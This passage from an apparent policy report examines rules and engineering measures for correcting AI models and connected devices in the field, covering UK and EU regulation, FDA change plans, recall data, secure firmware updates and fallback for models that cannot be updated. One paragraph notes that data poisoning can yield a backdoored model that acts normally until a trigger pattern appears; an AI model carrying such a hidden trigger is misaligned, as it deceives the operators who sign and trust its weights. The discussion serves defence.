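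Defence is the largest gap, because the Act points to no other EU law that would apply instead. Recital 26 only encourages member states to protect defence products at least as well as civilian ones. An army that buys a drone with a frozen model would have to write any right to corrections into its contract. It may have good reason to want corrections, since an opponent will look for inputs that the model gets wrong.

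## What do other update rules add, and is there evidence that such rules work?

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must deal with a product's flaws for a set period. Other rules require less but cover cases the Act leaves out. The UK makes manufacturers tell buyers how long they will provide updates, a new EU directive makes them pay for some of the harm a missing update causes, and a US directive makes government agencies replace old network equipment. The EU and the FDA also have rules for AI that cover a model's accuracy as well as its security.

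### The UK's published support periods

Since April 29, 2024, the UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) regime has required manufacturers of connected consumer products to avoid shared or easily guessed passwords, explain how to report a security flaw, and publish the minimum period for which they will provide security updates, with an end date. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a survey for the UK's technology department (DSIT), gives the maximum fine as £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 for each day that a breach continues.

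The regime sets no minimum length of support, so a manufacturer can comply by promising one year of updates for a dishwasher that lasts 13 years. None of the three requirements obliges the manufacturer to fix a particular flaw.

The UK regime is stricter than the Cyber Resilience Act in one respect. It applies to products made available to UK consumers, so shops could not sell off old stock that did not comply. It exempts medical devices, smart meters, electric vehicle chargers and most computers.

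### Paying for harm from a missing update

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that enter the market after December 9, 2026. It lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer when a defective product injures them or damages their property, and it treats software as a product. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The manufacturer loses that defence if the product is defective because it lacks an update needed to keep it safe and supplying that update was within the manufacturer's control.

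The directive makes leaving out updates more expensive, though it doesn't require anyone to write them. It also concerns safety in general, so it could cover drift, which the Cyber Resilience Act probably does not. Suppose a car's pedestrian detector misses more and more electric scooters. The carmaker has a retrained version that would help but doesn't release it, and one of its cars hits a rider. The rider could argue that the missing update made the car defective, but would normally have to prove the defect and its link to the injury.

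It is less clear how a court would treat a product with no update channel. The manufacturer might argue that supplying an update was never within its control. That argument seems weak if the manufacturer left out the channel to save money. The injured person could also argue that the design was defective from the start.

The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product enters the market, so the owner of a device that lasts 15 years could have no claim for the last five. Companies can't claim under the directive, so those whose websites Mirai knocked offline would get nothing under it from the makers of the cameras.

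### Replacing network equipment that has lost support

In February 2026, CISA issued a directive that puts the duty on owners instead of manufacturers. *CISA pushes Federal agencies to retire end-of-support edge devices* (Paganini, 2026) reports that US civilian agencies have 12 to 18 months to identify and replace "edge devices" that no longer receive security updates. The term refers to equipment at the edge of a network, not to edge AI. ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026) lists firewalls, routers, switches and load balancers (which distribute traffic among servers).

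The agencies must act when support ends, even if no one has found a flaw. They must first inventory their equipment, which should reveal devices they had forgotten. But the directive does not bind private companies or households. Its deadlines fall in 2027, so there are no results yet.

### Monitoring and correction under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on high-risk systems. These include AI for certain listed purposes, such as screening job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. Article 72 requires the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. If the provider has reason to think the system doesn't meet the Act's requirements, Article 20 requires the provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall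 it, as appropriate.

Those requirements include accuracy, so drift can trigger a correction even if nobody attacks the model. If the road camera helped control traffic signals, its detector might count as high-risk. The provider would then have to look for a rise in the detector's miss rate like the one electric scooters caused, which would be laborious for a camera with no data connection. The alarm sensor that listens for breaking glass probably isn't high-risk, so neither article would apply to it.

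Lawmakers have also postponed these duties, which now begin on December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. A model that nobody can change is therefore likely to remain exempt for as long as it is in use.

### Approving a model's changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer that retrains a medical AI model may need new permission from the FDA before it can send out the new weights. To reduce this delay, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA accepts it, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without applying again. The law that added section 524B also gave the FDA the power to accept these plans.

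A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes, the second explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and the third assesses their benefits and risks.

In a made-up example, the plan for software that flags possible bleeding in brain scans allows the manufacturer to retrain the model on more scans to reduce false alarms. The manufacturer must test each new version on 2,000 scans that it did not use in training, 400 of which show bleeding. It may release the version only if the model detects at least 95% of the bleeds and raises fewer false alarms than before. It must then tell hospitals what has changed.

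| Test result | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds detected, out of 400 | 380 (95%) | 384 (96%) |
| False alarms, out of 1,600 scans without bleeding | 160 (10%) | 112 (7%) |

The new model passes, so the manufacturer can release it. If it had detected only 376 bleeds (94%), the old model would have stayed in use. The manufacturer would have to apply to the FDA again to add tumour detection, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

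A model that passes can still have negative flips, which are cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. This model could have found ten bleeds that the old one missed, but missed six that the old one found. A careful plan would also limit negative flips, or at least require someone to review those six scans.

Such plans remove the wait for permission to correct a model, but they are voluntary and don't help if a device can't accept new weights.

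### When nobody can correct the product

The rules differ most when correction is impossible.

| Rule | Who must act | What triggers the duty | What happens if correction is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK PSTI regime | Manufacturers, importers and sellers | A breach of the three requirements | They may have to stop sales and warn customers, and the regulator can order a recall |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer | Injury or damage from a defect | It may have to pay compensation |
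| US removal directive | Federal agency that owns the equipment | End of the manufacturer's support | The agency replaces the equipment |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Provider | A high-risk system that doesn't meet the requirements | It withdraws, disables or recalls the system |
| FDA change control plan | Manufacturer that chose to have a plan | A change that the plan allows | The plan doesn't help, and the usual recall rules apply |

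Under the UK regime, a camera with a shared password that nobody can change breaches the rules, but one with an unfixable mistake in its network software may not. The AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, since Article 20 does not let a provider issue a warning in place of its four remedies. How well those remedies work depends on the device, however. Withdrawal only stops further sales, and a provider can't remotely disable a sensor that has no connection. For sensors already in use, that leaves a recall, which owners may ignore.

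### Support periods before and after the UK rule

The best evidence on whether such rules change manufacturers' behaviour comes from the UK, much of it from Which?, a consumer organisation that had campaigned for the law. Before the rule took effect, Which? asked 224 brands about their update policies. *Big brands leaving customers in the dark about abandoning support* reports that 31% gave a clear update period, 11% were vague, and 58% gave no answer or had no policy. Within days of the start date, Which? checked 128 brands. *How long will your smart tech last?* reports that 76 (59%) had a compliant policy, 23 had an unclear one, and 29 had none that the researchers could find.

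The share of brands with clear policies nearly doubled, but the two samples were different. About 69 brands (31%) had clear policies in the first survey, and 76 had them in the second. If the second survey left out the 96 least forthcoming brands, the rise would reflect almost no change in brands' policies. Response rates also vary without any new rule. DIGIT reported that 49% of brands replied to questions about support periods in an earlier Which? survey.

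Some improvement still seems likely, because several well-known brands published a support period for the first time, but it fell short of what manufacturers had expected. In DSIT's survey, which ended about six weeks before the deadline, only nine of 33 manufacturers already gave a support period for all their products, but 29 thought they were likely to comply in time. The true starting point may have been worse, because only 33 of the 394 manufacturers the researchers had identified took part, and some refused for fear of admitting they did not comply. The researchers also checked the websites of 70 manufacturers and found at least partial evidence of compliance with the support-period rule for only 13.

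The rule had much less effect on unbranded goods. Which?'s *Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech* examined 282 listings for cameras and doorbells in the first two days after the rule took effect and judged that 248 (88%) did not comply. The failures included all 82 listings on Temu and 98 of 100 on eBay. Many products had no identifiable brand, so there was no company website on which to publish a date. The regime does not make the marketplaces responsible, although Temu said it would require sellers to submit proof of compliance.

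### Compliance checks

Other early checks found similar problems. Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024) reported that SafeShark, a company that sells compliance services, had failed 92 of 124 products just after the rule took effect. Only a quarter of the product websites gave a support date.

In the regime's first year, the regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), assessed 82 devices and found that 75% of those covered by the rules failed to comply to some degree. That figure doesn't show how common breaches are across the market, because OPSS does not say it chose the devices at random. The figure also combines minor and serious failures.

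In the second year, OPSS completed more than 100 product assessments and checked over 200 policies on reporting flaws, according to its *Delivery Report 2025/26*. Its account of this work gives no compliance rate, so it doesn't show whether manufacturers improved. OPSS said it used the year partly to build evidence for future enforcement. Its published list of enforcement actions from October 2025 to March 2026 contains none under the PSTI regime. Manufacturers may reasonably doubt that they will face the £10 million fine.

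The record is longer for policies on reporting flaws, which the security company Copper Horse has surveyed since 2018. Its latest survey, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026), found that 136 of 491 manufacturers worldwide (27.7%) had a policy that also specified when they would respond, according to IoT Insider. The 2023 survey found that 42 of 446 (9.4%) met the UK's requirements on reporting flaws. If the two tests are equivalent, the share almost tripled. The UK rule may have helped, but the share of manufacturers with any policy had already risen from 9.7% in 2018 to 31% in 2023, before the rule applied.

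All these checks measure what manufacturers publish. No study has yet measured whether the UK regime has reduced attacks on connected products or the harm they cause. Researchers could find out by counting infected devices in the UK and in similar countries before and after April 2024, as others did by network for Mirai. They would also need to know the devices' ages, since most devices in British homes just after the rule took effect would have been bought before it. There can't be such evidence for the AI Act's correction duties or the new liability directive because neither applies yet.

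### What recalls of AI medical devices show

Medical devices have better records. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for recalls of 950 AI-enabled devices the agency had cleared. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). They counted a recall separately for each device it affected, so a single fault could appear several times.

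Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost functions. Another 27 concerned physical or biochemical hazards, which an AI model is unlikely to have caused. Even a measurement error may come from a sensor or ordinary software, so the study doesn't show how many recalls were due to faulty weights.

The FDA also uses the word "recall" for corrections made where the device is, including software updates, so some of the 182 recalls may have been successful corrections. Lee and colleagues found that 108 were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. However, they did not count software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, so the study misses faults fixed that way.

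Recalls were most common soon after clearance. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall within a year. The rate then fell to about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the following two. If drift caused most recalls, the rate would probably rise as models aged. But hospitals may not notice drift, and manufacturers can't recall a device for an error nobody has found.

The study's main finding was that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. In a later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled, and found weaker evidence for this link. They estimated that the recall rate was 39% higher for devices with missing information about clinical studies, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower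 to 252% higher. The US health department also told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the first study's numbers, but did not say which ones it doubted.

Neither study tests an update rule, because neither compares devices that were subject to one with devices that were not. The number of recalls would also be a poor measure of whether such a rule works, since a rule that made manufacturers monitor their models more closely could increase recalls while making patients safer.

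### Costs and products withdrawn early

Manufacturers object that these rules cost money, especially for small companies. In DSIT's survey, 25 of 31 expected higher costs, and 17 of 33 planned to pass some of them on to consumers. The survey was too small to compare companies by size and did not estimate the cost per product. Manufacturers generally found the requirements technically easy to meet, apart from committing to a support period, which can depend on how long their suppliers maintain components.

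Publishing a date should cost a small company little, but providing the updates costs it much more per camera than it costs a large one. At the $200,000 a year assumed earlier, patching costs $2 per camera for a company that has sold 100,000 and about $67 for one that has sold 3,000. A rule that sets a minimum support period therefore puts far more pressure on small manufacturers than the UK's rule does. Some might share software or pay a larger company to maintain it, while others would stop selling connected products.

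Another objection is that rules make companies throw away usable goods. Six of 31 manufacturers expected to dispose of stock that did not comply, and seven expected to sell it outside the UK. These were forecasts, and some of the waste came from applying the rule to goods already in shops, which the Cyber Resilience Act largely avoids. Selling the goods abroad avoids waste but moves their flaws to another country, and an infected camera there can still attack a British website.

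Products can also stop working when support ends, as Hive announced its View security cameras would in August 2025. Hive had decided to end support before the UK rule applied, so the rule did not cause this. Owners had more than a year's notice.

### Whether a published date shortens support

A manufacturer that has to publish a minimum update period might choose a short one and stop issuing updates when it ends. The two Which? surveys allow a rough check of whether this happens.

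| Product | Stated before the rule | Stated just after it began |
|---|---|---|
| LG washing machines | 2 years from launch | 5 years |
| Ezviz cameras | 2 years from launch | Until 2031 |
| Tado thermostats | No answer | Until at least 2034 |
| V-Tech baby monitors | No answer | At least 4 years from purchase |
| Samsung washing machines | 5 years from launch | 5 years |
| Beko dishwashers | No clear policy | 1 year |
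| Hisense televisions | 8 years after sales end (2022), then no answer (2023) | 2 years from launch |

Critics of published dates would predict Hisense's change, but the company had already stopped stating the longer period before the rule applied. LG and Ezviz moved in the opposite direction, and LG had announced five years of support for its new televisions before the deadline. These are well-known brands picked from a longer list, so they can't show what happened to the average support period.

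Manufacturers can keep updating a device after its published minimum support period ends. Google said it was still sending critical security updates to its Nest Thermostat E after official support had ended in August 2022. Nobody seems to have recorded how often companies do this, or whether they do it less often once they have published an end date.

If a manufacturer stops support at a short minimum, the exposure is large. At the rates assumed earlier for home devices, a dishwasher kept for 13 years would accumulate about 29 flaw-years with one year of support and about three with ten years. Either support period would comply with the UK rule as long as the manufacturer published the date support ends.

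## Should a fielded model have an update channel, and what protects people if it has none?

Most of the rules described so far favour products that can receive updates. But an update channel also creates risks, some of them worse for AI models than for firmware. Whether a manufacturer should build one depends on how well the design controls those risks and on what else would protect people if the model could never change.

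### The case against an update channel

An update channel lets someone run new software on other people's devices, which is also what many attackers want. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, published *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) as an advisory document. The document calls an update "authorized remote code execution" and warns that any weakness in the process helps attackers take control. The traffic sensors had such a weakness, and so did the Polish controllers that attackers disabled with corrupted firmware.

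Security expert Dan Geer worried about long-lived devices that cannot be managed remotely, but he was also wary of remote management itself. In his keynote at the Black Hat security conference, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (Geer, 2014), he argued that skilled opponents would concentrate on a device's remote management functions. According to the text reproduced by Kill Screen, he expected them to use those functions to keep control for a long time, probably without the owner knowing.

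As a rough calculation, suppose attackers take over 2% of a product's unpatchable devices each year, and patches would reduce this to 0.2%. The update channel then saves 1.8% of the devices each year. Suppose also that an attacker who stole the manufacturer's signing key could take over every device. The channel would then do more harm than good on average only if the chance of such a theft was above 1.8% a year, or about once in 56 years. But the average understates the objection, because a city can cope with losing 2% of its traffic sensors over a year far more easily than with losing all of them at once.

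An update channel also gives whoever legitimately controls it lasting power over the devices. A supplier could remove a function or change how a device behaves, and its government could order it to do so. Nine agencies from seven countries warn in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that foreign companies may have to follow their governments' directions, even against a customer's interests. The agencies were discussing data, but the same is true of updates. Signed updates don't protect against this, because the supplier holds the signing key.

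Even an honest supplier can send out a faulty update. Buliński told Help Net Security that staff can fix a failed cloud update in five minutes, but a failed update to devices in the field may disable the whole fleet.

With AI models, a mistake in an update may be harder to see. Every new language model that Sheng and Lu studied failed some problems that its predecessor had solved. The owner of a frozen model can at least learn its errors and plan around them. If a hospital knows that a model often misses hairline fractures, it can ask a doctor to check for those. A new version may detect the fractures but miss something that no doctor has been asked to check.

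Deliberate tampering is harder to detect too, because reviewers can't read a change in weights the way they can read source code. Data poisoning could produce a model that works normally until its input contains a particular pattern. If the manufacturer didn't notice, it would sign the weights and every device would accept them.

These objections justify leaving a remote channel out of some products, such as the bearing monitor that only turns on a warning light. They are much weaker against a channel that a technician operates by hand. An attacker would have to visit each device or deceive the technician, and a mistake would spread only as fast as the technician could travel.

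### How a secure update works

Moran and colleagues set out a procedure for delivering updates safely. It relies on a manifest, a small file that describes the update and that nobody can alter without the device noticing. An update goes through these steps:

1. The author, usually the manufacturer, creates the new firmware and a manifest. The manifest identifies the devices the update is for and has a sequence number that rises with each release. The author then signs it.
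2. The author gives both files to the operator, the organisation that runs the devices from day to day. The author can't send them to the devices directly, so the operator decides whether and when to release the update.
3. The device checks the signature on the manifest, whether the signer has permission to update it, whether the update is meant for it, and whether the sequence number is newer than that of its current version.
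4. The device downloads the firmware, checks that it matches the manifest, and stores it in a second slot. The working version stays in the first slot, so a power cut does no harm.
5. The device restarts. Its start-up program checks the new firmware again and runs it.
6. If the new firmware doesn't start or work properly, the device returns to the version in the first slot. Some devices instead start a small recovery program that can fetch working firmware, for instance over USB.

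Moran and colleagues do not specify how the device should decide whether the new version works. Many designs use a trial start, in which the device runs the new version provisionally and keeps it only if it passes a check.

The sequence number stops an attacker from sending a device an old update that the manufacturer really did sign, then exploiting a flaw that later versions fixed. Without it, a burglar could restore an old model that is easy to fool. The rule against older versions needs an exception for the copy in the first slot, so that the device can return to it. If the manufacturer discovers weeks later that a new model is worse, it can sign the old weights again under a higher number.

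The procedure can also limit a supplier's power by requiring two signatures for updates to devices in critical infrastructure, one from the author and one from the operator. A water company could then refuse an update, or test it for a month before signing. This is one way to meet Geer's demand that a device with remote management be able to refuse a command. It would do little for the owner of a home camera, because the manufacturer is often also the operator and would provide both signatures. The water company can test new weights, but it can't inspect them for hidden behaviour.

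A manufacturer can limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it on a few devices first. Suppose it has 100,000 devices and starts with 1,000. If the update disables one device in 100, about ten will fail and the manufacturer can stop. If it disables one in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that none of the first batch will fail, and the full release would then disable about 100 devices. A small first batch can therefore prevent widespread failures but may miss rare faults. It also works only if somebody notices the failures, and a camera whose new model overlooks people in dark coats will seem to work normally.

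Signature checks may stop being secure while the device is still in use. Quantum computers may eventually work out a secret signing key from the matching public key, and in 2021 Moran and colleagues cited a worst-case estimate of about 2030. A device that a factory installs in 2027 and keeps for 15 years will still be checking signatures in 2042. If the program that checks signatures is in ROM, nobody can switch it to a stronger method later, so Moran and colleagues recommend using signatures that quantum computers are not expected to break.

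### What a model needs besides new weights

An AI model rarely works on raw data from a sensor. Darvishi describes a motion sensor that records movement in three directions, 62.5 times a second. The device reduces two seconds of data, or 375 readings, to 33 numbers, such as the strength and main frequencies of the movement, and the model receives only these numbers. If engineers trained a new model on numbers calculated slightly differently, the device would still accept and run it, but many of its answers would be wrong.

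An update therefore has to include the matching preprocessing or confirm that the device already has it. Manifests make this possible because they can list what an update depends on. *Edge AI Models*, a guide by the update software supplier Mender, describes a similar arrangement for a voice assistant with separate models for recognising speech, composing replies and speaking. The server can withhold a new language model from a device if it needs a different version of the speech model.

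The thresholds that turn a model's scores into actions also have to match the model. Suppose an alarm sounds when a model's score for breaking glass is above 0.8. The old model usually gave real breakages about 0.9. A retrained model gives them about 0.7 and other sounds less than 0.2, so it distinguishes them better, but with the old threshold it would miss most breakages. Darvishi recommends documenting and testing such rules together with the model and giving them a version number.

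When a device tries out an updated model, it needs to check more than whether the model responds. In Mender's example, the device saves the old language model, loads the new one and waits for a response. If the new model crashes, for example because it needs more memory than the device has, the device restores the old one. This check is useful because a model can crash even when its file is complete and correctly signed. But a response shows only that the model is running, so a doorbell model that identified every visitor as a burglar would still pass.

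The device can check for this with an acceptance test, in which it runs the new model on stored inputs whose correct answers are known. Each two-second recording from Darvishi's motion sensor takes up 750 bytes, so 100 would need only 75 kilobytes. If faulty preprocessing made the model wrong half the time, the test would reveal it immediately. But if a new error affected only 1% of inputs, the 100 recordings would have a 37% chance of missing it, so the manufacturer has to look for rare errors before the release, with far more data. Stored recordings also bypass the sensor, so they can't show that it has come loose or changed in sensitivity.

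Having a channel doesn't mean that every improved model is worth installing. Bensalem, Gentzen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Self-Learning and Model Versioning for AI-native O-RAN Edge*, simulated a mobile phone network that uses many AI models. A program learned when to replace each model by trying to maximise a score,

*αw*₃*v* − (1 − *α*)(*w*₁*ψ* + *w*₂*σ*),

where *v* is accuracy, *ψ* is delay and *σ* is the disruption from frequent updates. The other symbols are weightings that the researchers can adjust. For models that had to respond within 10 milliseconds, the program tended to keep the existing version. It was readier to replace models with slower tasks, where an update hardly affected delays.

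The result depends partly on the weightings. Bensalem and colleagues also assume that each new version is more accurate, but a real update can make a model worse, which gives operators another reason to wait.

An update channel with these protections seems better than none for a device that is already online and whose errors could hurt someone. Attackers can reach such a device anyway, and without a channel they may be the only ones who can change it. If a device has no other reason to be online, updating it by cable or USB stick provides most of the benefit with much less risk.

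### Six measures for a model that cannot change

Some models will have no update channel, because their weights are in ROM or because adding a channel would cost too much. Six other measures can reduce the harm from these models' errors. The table shows how each measure would affect three kinds of problem.

| Measure | Attack over a network | Input made to fool the model | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
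| Isolation | Blocks most attacks | Little effect | No effect |
| Limit on outputs | Reduces the harm | Reduces the harm | Reduces the harm |
| Fixed end of life | Ends the exposure on a set date | Ends the exposure on a set date | Stops errors from growing after that date |
| Replacement by hand | Works if the new device lacks the flaw | May fail, since attacks can transfer | Restores accuracy for a while |
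| Register of devices | Helps to find the devices | Helps to find the devices | Helps to find the devices |
| Small rewritable part | Can switch off a targeted function | Can block known attacks | Can correct a few errors |

Hospitals and factories already use isolation widely, as with the Contec monitors and network zones. Isolation can also protect the rest of a plant from the model. CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI system without giving the system a permanent route back in. If the model only recommends maintenance, it can then make a mistake without moving a valve. This protection doesn't work if the model has to control the valve. Isolation can also hide drift, because nobody outside receives the data that would show the model getting worse.

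A limit on outputs is a simple program, with nothing learned from data, that stands between the model and the equipment. Suppose a model chooses the chlorine dose *u* for a water supply, and engineers have decided that the dose must stay between 0.5 and 2 milligrams per litre. The program passes on

min(max(*u*, 0.5), 2).

If the model outputs a dose of 40, the program that enforces the limits makes the pump deliver 2. Engineers can test this program far more thoroughly than a neural network, and it works whether drift, an attacker or a broken sensor caused the error. But it can't detect an error inside the limits, so if the water needs 1.5 and the model outputs 0.5, the pump delivers 0.5.

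Limits work less well for models that recognise things. If a car's model fails to detect a pedestrian, there is no excessive output to cut back, and the car needs a second way to detect obstacles, such as radar. False alarms are easier to limit, for instance by requiring the same answer several times in a row. This works best when errors in successive pictures are independent, which they seldom are. If they were, a camera that wrongly reports a burglar in 1% of pictures would do so three times in a row only once in a million. But a shadow that causes a false alarm from a frozen model in one picture will probably still be there in the next two.

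Darvishi recommends surrounding models with such safeguards, along with fallback states and timers that detect a stuck program. His paper synthesizes engineering practice, so it doesn't show how much these safeguards reduce harm in the field.

### Geer's argument for devices that expire

Geer argued in his keynote that if an embedded system has no remote management, nobody can fix a flaw discovered late without visiting every device. He thought this would usually be infeasible because the owner can't find some of the devices, can't get back to others, and has too many to visit. If the system does have remote management, he said, opponents will attack the remote management. He concluded that a system without remote management must be certain to stop working by some fixed time, and that a system with it must be able to protect itself.

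CIO's *Embedded systems life form says In-Q-Tel security chief* quotes the security chief as saying that the longer a device stays in use, the surer it is that someone will hijack it, and that its manufacturer may go out of business first. An owner can ignore a published end-of-support date, but can't accidentally leave a device running if it switches itself off.

The exposure formula for home devices shows what expiry could achieve. With two flaws found every five years (*r* = 0.4), an unpatchable device kept for 15 years accumulates 45 flaw-years. If it expires after 7.5 years and an identical product without the known flaws replaces it, each of the two accumulates 0.4 × 7.5²/2 = 11.25 flaw-years, for a total of 22.5. More generally, using *n* devices in succession over *L* years gives

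*n* × *r*(*L*/*n*)²/2 = *rL*²/(2*n*) flaw-years,

so doubling the number of devices halves the exposure. Expiry is still a poor substitute for patches. To match the 1.5 flaw-years of a device that receives patches within three months, the owner would need 30 devices, or a new one every six months.

The gain disappears if the second device has the same flaws as the first. After 7.5 years, people will have found three flaws on average. If the replacement ships with all three, they add 3 × 7.5 = 22.5 flaw-years, and the total returns to 45. Geer described an attack that would force people to throw away their home routers, and he expected the replacements in shops to have the same sort of vulnerabilities. An expiry rule would therefore work only with a duty to fix known flaws before sale, such as the one in the Cyber Resilience Act.

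Expiry could also limit the effect of drift. Suppose electric scooters rise steadily from none to 25% of the objects on a road over 15 years. The road camera described earlier, which misses 40% of scooters and 2% of other objects, would miss an average of about 6.8% of all objects over that time. Replacing it halfway through with a camera that misses only 2% of all objects, including scooters, would reduce the average to about 3.2%.

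The obvious objection to expiry is that a device may stop when somebody needs it. If a company sells 50,000 burglar alarm sensors that expire after ten years, and 5% of owners miss the warning, 2,500 homes will have an alarm that doesn't work. For a heart implant or the only pump in a flooded tunnel, stopping could be worse than almost any flaw. Expiry also wastes working hardware, an objection Anderson raised about cars.

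Attackers may target the expiry mechanism. An anonymous commenter on Slashdot (2014) asked what would happen if someone switched off 100,000 devices by sending them a false date. The comment carries little authority, but the risk is real for any device that gets the date from a network. A device could instead count its own running hours and expire after about 65,700, or 7.5 years of continuous use. An attacker would then have to break into the device to make it expire early. If the count began at first use, devices from the same batch would also be less likely to stop on the same day.

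Geer was writing about whole devices, but manufacturers can often let only the AI model expire. A door lock could stop recognising faces and go back to using a key, and a camera could keep recording without identifying anyone. This removes most of the objection for products that are useful without AI. It doesn't help with the breaking-glass sensor, which has no function without its model. There, a loud warning several months before the model expires and a replacement sent by post would probably be safer than a silent shutdown.

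### Replacement, registers and small corrections

Replacing a device, or the chip that holds its model, is the surest way to remove a flaw that software can't fix. It works best when the devices are valuable, few and easy to find, as with Taalas's cards in a data centre or equipment on buses that return to the same depot every night. Buliński warns that sending an engineer to a site can eliminate a project's profit. If a company earns $20 on each sensor and a visit costs $150, visiting about 13% of the sensors would use up the earnings from all of them.

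A recall depends on knowing who has the devices. Suppose 70% of buyers register a product, 80% of those can still be reached when a flaw appears, and 60% of those respond. The recall then covers 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 34%, of the devices. Raising any one of these shares to 100% would still leave at least 44% of the devices in use. Medtronic wrote to insulin pump users repeatedly, which suggests that even patients with a strong reason to respond may not.

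The register should also record which model each device contains, since several brands may use the same one. Connected devices can report this themselves. In Mender's example, the voice assistant regularly sends a server the names of its models and whether they are working. For devices that never connect, the manufacturer has to rely on sales records and a label showing the model's version. CISA and its partners advise operators to list their AI components and any equipment that depends on them, so that operators know what else will stop when they turn a model off. The register must also be kept secure, because a list of homes with faulty alarms would be useful to burglars.

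The last measure is to leave a small part of the system rewritable. Mender's voice assistant keeps the written instructions for how its language model should reply in a file of about 5 kilobytes, while the model takes up about 375 megabytes. At one kilobyte a second, the instructions would arrive in about five seconds and the model in more than four days. The same approach would suit a model in ROM. The rewritable part could hold an adapter, the thresholds for an alarm, or just a switch that turns the model off.

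A small replaceable part of this kind can correct only some errors, as the experiments with adapters showed. It is also an update channel, so it needs the same signatures and version checks as any other. Otherwise, an attacker could silence the alarm by raising its threshold to 1, without touching the weights. Mender lists as an advantage that a reviewer who isn't an engineer can approve new instructions without anyone rebuilding the model. That is reasonable for a change of tone, but a few words can greatly change a language model's behaviour, so a small file may need as much testing as a large one.

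### Fallback and human override in industrial control

On December 3, 2025, CISA and its partners published the most detailed official advice on combining these measures. The guidance is voluntary and meant for operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies treat drift as a safety problem, and they recommend checking first whether an established technology would do the job without AI.

They advise operators to decide in advance how badly an AI system may perform before the process returns to ordinary automation or manual control. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace it. In one example, a company wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. If the model became unreliable, the company could return to servicing the generator at fixed intervals. Fallback is harder if the company has already removed the older system to save money.

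The agencies also advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person in the loop, and write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They suggest contracts that let the operator, rather than the supplier, turn AI features off. But they acknowledge that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before anyone notices. If a tank can overflow in 30 seconds and an operator needs two minutes to understand an alarm, an automatic limit has to prevent the overflow because the operator can't act in time.

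The agencies recommend regularly updating and validating models, and testing a system away from live equipment before using it. Updating is harder if a plant also follows their advice to avoid permanent connections into the control network, but staff can carry updates in by hand or pass them through a controlled transfer point, with some delay. A model in ROM can't be updated, so the plant has to rely on fallback and override.

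Owners of such models would especially benefit from the agencies' recommendation that suppliers tell customers when they find signs that an AI system can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, in addition to reporting ordinary security flaws. That would include errors that no attacker is exploiting, which most of the disclosure policies that Piao and colleagues studied did not clearly cover. An owner who learned of such an error could tighten the limits on the model's output or turn it off.

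Manual control also requires people who know how to use it. The agencies warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it, and suggest training them to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. The staff of the smaller Polish heat plant could restart it themselves, but a plant where a model has run the process for ten years may have nobody left who has run it by hand, unless staff practise from time to time with the model switched off.
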